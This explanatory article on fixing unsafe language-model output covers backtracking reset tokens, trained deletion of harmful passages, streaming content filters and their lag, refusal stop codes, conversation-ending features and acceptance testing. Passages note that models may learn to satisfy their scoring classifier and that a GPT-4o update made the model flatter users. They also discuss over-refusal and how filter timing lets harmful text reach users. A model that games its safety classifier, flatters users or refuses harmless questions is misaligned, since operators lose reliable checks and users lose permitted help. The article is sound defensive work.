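With two documents per question, FARO reduced the gender bias of Llama 3.1 8B from −0.80 to 0.02. Its documents scored 0.89 for relevance, on a scale from 0 (the least relevant of the top 20 candidates) to 1 (the most relevant). Across four models, two kinds of bias and three numbers of documents, the measured bias met the target in 17 of 24 cases. FARO missed the target in every political bias test of Gemma 2 9B, where the score with two documents went from −0.145 to −0.155. With Qwen 2.5 7B, it overshot, moving the bias from −0.38 to 0.14.

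Adding documents also made some models refuse less often. Gemma declined to choose on 89% of the political questions without documents and on 15.5% with one document. Mistral's refusal rate fell from 65.5% to zero. These questions were harmless, so the change may have been an improvement, but an operator who adds a search step should rerun the refusal tests.

The method requires someone to label the documents by group, and it makes sense only when the two answers are equally good. Giving equal space to critics who call 15-minute cities a surveillance plot would create the same false debate that researchers found in Google's summaries.

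### How backtracking works

Backtracking lets a model abandon a harmful answer it has already begun. Zhang and colleagues added a reset token to the vocabulary and trained two models to use it.

1. They started with requests that each had one safe answer and one unsafe answer, and used a classifier to find an opening of the unsafe answer that was already unsafe.
2. They gave the model the request and that opening, and trained it to produce the reset token followed by the safe answer. They did not train it to produce the unsafe opening, which would have made such openings more likely.
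3. They then trained it on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. In some pairs, the preferred answer began unsafely, reset and ended safely, while the rejected one stayed unsafe. In others, the preferred answer was safe throughout, while the rejected one began safely, reset for no reason and became unsafe.
4. When the finished model produces a reset token, the software discards the token and everything before it, and returns only what follows.

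When asked about weeds in a lawn, the model might produce "Treat the weeds with petrol", then the reset token, then "Pull the weeds up by hand." The user receives only the last sentence. The discarded text stays in the model's input while the model writes the replacement, which may help it avoid the same mistake.

The researchers tested the models on 1,033 harmful prompts. According to the paper's results table, adding backtracking to training on the same data reduced the share of unsafe answers from 5.2% to 1.5% for Llama-3-8B and from 10.8% to 6.1% for Gemma-2-2B. The abstract gives Llama's rate without backtracking as 6.1%, which would make the improvement fourfold instead of about three and a half times. Scores on a general test of helpfulness rose slightly for Llama and fell slightly for Gemma.

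Most of the benefit came from the third step. Llama reset on only 0.2% of the prompts after the second step, but on 49.9% after the third. That is far more often than the ordinary model gave an unsafe answer, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that some of the resets discarded safe text.

On these harmful prompts, users would have waited about one second longer on average for the first useful word, and the system produced about 12% less useful text per second. Making the reset token slightly less likely removed most of this slowdown with little loss of safety. On tests unrelated to safety, the models almost never reset.

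When the researchers made the reset token much less likely, unsafe answers doubled. That implies a rate of about 3%, still below the ordinary model's 5.2%, so some of the improvement may have come from the extra training rather than the resets. The researchers used the same classifier, Llama Guard 2, to help select the training examples and to score the results. The models may therefore have learned partly to produce answers that this classifier labels safe, and the measured improvement might have been smaller with a different classifier.

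### Removing only the faulty passage

A reset wastes acceptable text if a long answer contains only one bad sentence. *BSAFE* (Sel, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained models to mark the harmful passage and replace it, but the model first had to write the passage out again. Sel and colleagues' 2026 method uses two special tokens instead. The first indicates the kind of violation, and the second gives the number of tokens to delete. The software removes that many tokens from the output and then adds whatever the model writes next.

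The researchers created training examples by inserting harmful passages into good answers, so they knew exactly how much the model should delete and how the answer should continue. After training on 300,000 examples, the model wrote its own answers, and a second model scored them.

| What the model did | Reward |
|---|---|
| Wrote a safe answer and deleted nothing | 1 |
| Deleted a harmful passage and continued safely and usefully | 1 |
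| Deleted a harmful passage but continued badly | −0.2 |
| Deleted a harmless passage | −0.5 |
| Left a harmful passage in place | −1 |

These numbers determine how cautious the model should become. Let q be the chance that a passage is harmful, and suppose every replacement is good. Deleting the passage earns q − 0.5(1 − q) on average, and keeping it earns (1 − q) − q. Deleting earns more when q exceeds 3/7, or about 43%. A developer who wanted fewer needless deletions could change the penalty for them from −0.5 to −1, which would raise the threshold to 50%.

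On harmful requests from a collection of chats, the new method cut the share of harmful answers from 24–28% to 1–2% in models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. In one test, the rate fell from 24% to 1%. It rose to 18% when the researchers blocked all deletions, and to 7% when they blocked only those in the middle of an answer. So the deletions account for most of the improvement, and mid-answer deletions contribute to it.

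Harmful answers fell to between 2% and 4% even with a weaker scoring model that was right 82% of the time. Scores for knowledge, reasoning and mathematics barely changed, although those tests would not show whether a model had started deleting harmless passages on sensitive subjects. Only someone who can retrain the model can use this repair, and training each model took about 800 GPU hours.

### Filters and words already on the screen

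An operator can add a filter without retraining the model. Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service runs classifiers on both the user's prompt and the model's answer. The main choice is when the filter checks the answer.

| When the filter reads | Delay for the user | Harmful text the user may see |
|---|---|---|
| After the whole answer, before display | Until the answer is complete | Only what the filter misses |
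| In chunks, before each chunk appears | Short pauses | Earlier chunks that looked harmless alone |
| While the text is already appearing | None | Everything shown before the filter reacts |

A filter has the most information when it checks the whole answer. For example, it can detect whether a warning follows a dangerous instruction. But if a model produces 100 tokens per second, the user waits five seconds to see any of a 500-token answer.

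By default, Azure checks text in chunks before releasing it. Microsoft's *Announcing key updates to Responsible AI features and content filters* describes an optional "Asynchronous Filter", which releases text immediately and checks it afterwards. Microsoft says the filter's signal can lag by up to about 1,000 characters, or roughly 170 English words, which is enough for a dangerous dose and instructions for taking it. An application can still remove the text from a screen, but a voice assistant will already have spoken it.

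Holding back more text before displaying it keeps more harmful output off the screen but adds delay. Suppose the filter detects harm only after processing d tokens of a harmful passage, and the software always holds back the latest B tokens. The user then sees d − B harmful tokens, or none if B is at least d. If d is 60 and B is 20, the user sees 40 harmful tokens. Raising B to 60 prevents this but, at 100 tokens per second, increases the delay from 0.2 to 0.6 seconds. In practice d varies, so any short buffer will let some harmful text through.

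The same limit applies to backtracking. If a model deletes its last 80 tokens and the software has held back only 30, the user has already seen 50 of them.

Developers have a reason to choose the weaker setting, because it makes an app feel faster. *Azure OpenAI Slow to Stream*, an AI SDK help page for programmers whose text arrives slowly and in large chunks, reports that some users solved the problem by switching to the asynchronous filter. The switch also lets more harmful text through, so an investigator should record which setting the product was using.

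False alarms are the other drawback. Suppose that one answer in 1,000 is harmful, and a filter stops 90% of harmful answers and 1% of harmless ones. Out of 100,000 answers, it stops 90 harmful ones and 999 harmless ones, so about 92% of the answers it stops are harmless. Anthropic launched its Fable 5 model with a broad filter that passed every biology and cybersecurity topic to another model, Opus 4.8. It accepted the false alarms so that it could release Fable 5 sooner for everything else, and it promised to reduce them later.

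### Stop signals

When a filter stops an answer, the rest of the product needs a signal that this happened. The code that shows why an answer ended can provide it. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* lists separate codes for a completed answer, the length limit, a stop string, a full context window and a refusal, among other reasons. AWS, Amazon's cloud service, has one code for a guardrail that intervened and another for filtered content.

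An operator can easily overlook refusals. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* warns that a refusal by the company's safety classifiers arrives as a successful response, so software that monitors only error rates will not detect it. Counting only the refusal codes would miss refusals that the model itself writes, such as "I can't help with that", because they arrive as ordinary text.

After a classifier stops an answer, the developer has to remove or rephrase the message that triggered it, or clear the conversation. Otherwise the refusals continue. A chatbot that suddenly refuses every harmless question may therefore be reacting to a message much earlier in the chat.

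The developer can also pass the request to another model. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* describes what happens when the first model has already produced part of an answer. If the product shows text as the model writes it, the partial text stays visible and the second model continues from it. If the product waits for the full response, the interface drops the partial text and the second model starts again. A tester who uses a different mode from the product's could therefore get a different answer from the one users see.

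For about an hour afterwards, requests in the same conversation may go straight to the second model. A tester who reruns a question during that time could judge the wrong model without noticing. Each response includes the name of the model that produced it, so the test record should include that name. The repair also has to work on the second model, since that model answers the requests most likely to cause trouble.

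### Models that can end a conversation

In August 2025, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 the ability to end chats in its consumer apps, mainly as part of its research into whether AI models might have welfare that matters. Claude may end a chat only when a user asks it to, or as a last resort after repeated attempts to redirect a harmful or abusive conversation have failed. Anthropic directs it not to end a chat when someone may be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others.

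The Decoder's *Claude models can now end conversations with abusive users* says that the model kept chatting when a reporter tried to trigger the feature. This is weak evidence, because it was one informal attempt and the feature is meant for extreme cases.

Ending a chat does little to repair a bad answer, because the user can immediately start a new chat or edit an earlier message and continue from there. It is also the wrong response to the problem OpenAI described, in which safeguards may weaken during long conversations with people in distress. Those users need the safeguards to keep working, and ending the chat could make things worse for them.

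### The acceptance test

The operator should set the pass marks before making the repair, and withhold some of the test cases from the people who make it. Otherwise they may fix the product's behavior on the test cases without fixing the underlying fault.

| Test | What to run | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Original case | The saved input, pages and settings, enough times to detect the old failure rate | The repair does not work at all |
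| Reworded cases | Several forms of the request, including leading questions and other languages | The repair covers only one wording |
| Harmless cases | Similar requests that deserve an answer | The repair causes over-refusal |
| Fresh sources | Newly retrieved pages, and pages that quote the bad advice in order to criticise it | The repair removed one page but not the weakness |
| Long conversations | The same request after many turns, with and without an earlier mistake | The repair works only in a new chat |

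The operator should run the old and new versions side by side on the same day. Otherwise, a better answer next week may come from better source pages rather than the repair. If the repair combines several changes, the operator has to test the final combination as well as each part. The OpenAI update that made GPT-4o flatter users combined changes that had each looked beneficial alone.

Suppose an operator tries two repairs on the lawn assistant. The first blocks answers to the exact query that failed. The second checks both the retrieved pages and the answer for dangerous advice. The results below are invented.

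| Test | Before | Query switched off | Check added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original question: dangerous answers in 100 runs | 24 | 0 | 1 |
| Ten rewordings, ten runs each: dangerous answers in 100 | 21 | 20 | 3 |
| Articles that mock the advice: dangerous answers in 100 | 18 | 18 | 2 |
| After 20 turns: dangerous answers in 100 | 26 | 25 | 9 |
| Harmless gardening questions refused, out of 200 | 4 | 4 | 13 |

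The first repair works perfectly on the original question but hardly at all on others. Anyone who tested only the reported query would have approved it, and the fault would have returned, as the glue problem did.

The second repair is much better but not ready. Nine failures in 100 after a long chat is too many for advice that could start a fire, and the check has probably caused some over-refusal. If ten harmless questions went from answered to refused and one went from refused to answered, a split at least that uneven would occur about 1% of the time if the check had no effect on refusals. The operator could look at the ten new refusals to see what triggers the check, then restart the long chats from successive points to find where the failures begin.

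Monitoring has to continue after release, because users will ask things that no tester thought of. Random checks alone are slow to find rare faults. If one answer in 10,000 is dangerous and staff review 1,000 random answers a day, they have about a 10% chance of finding a dangerous one on any given day and need 30 days to reach a 95% chance. They will find problems sooner if they also read users' complaints and sample answers on risky topics.

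Releasing the repair to 1% of users first limits the damage while the operator monitors the results. The operator should track the model's refusals separately from the filter's. A sudden rise in either may mean false alarms, while a sudden fall may mean that a safeguard has stopped working. The operator should rerun the acceptance test whenever the model, the system prompt, the search or the filter changes, and add each new failure to the test set, along with several rewordings of it.
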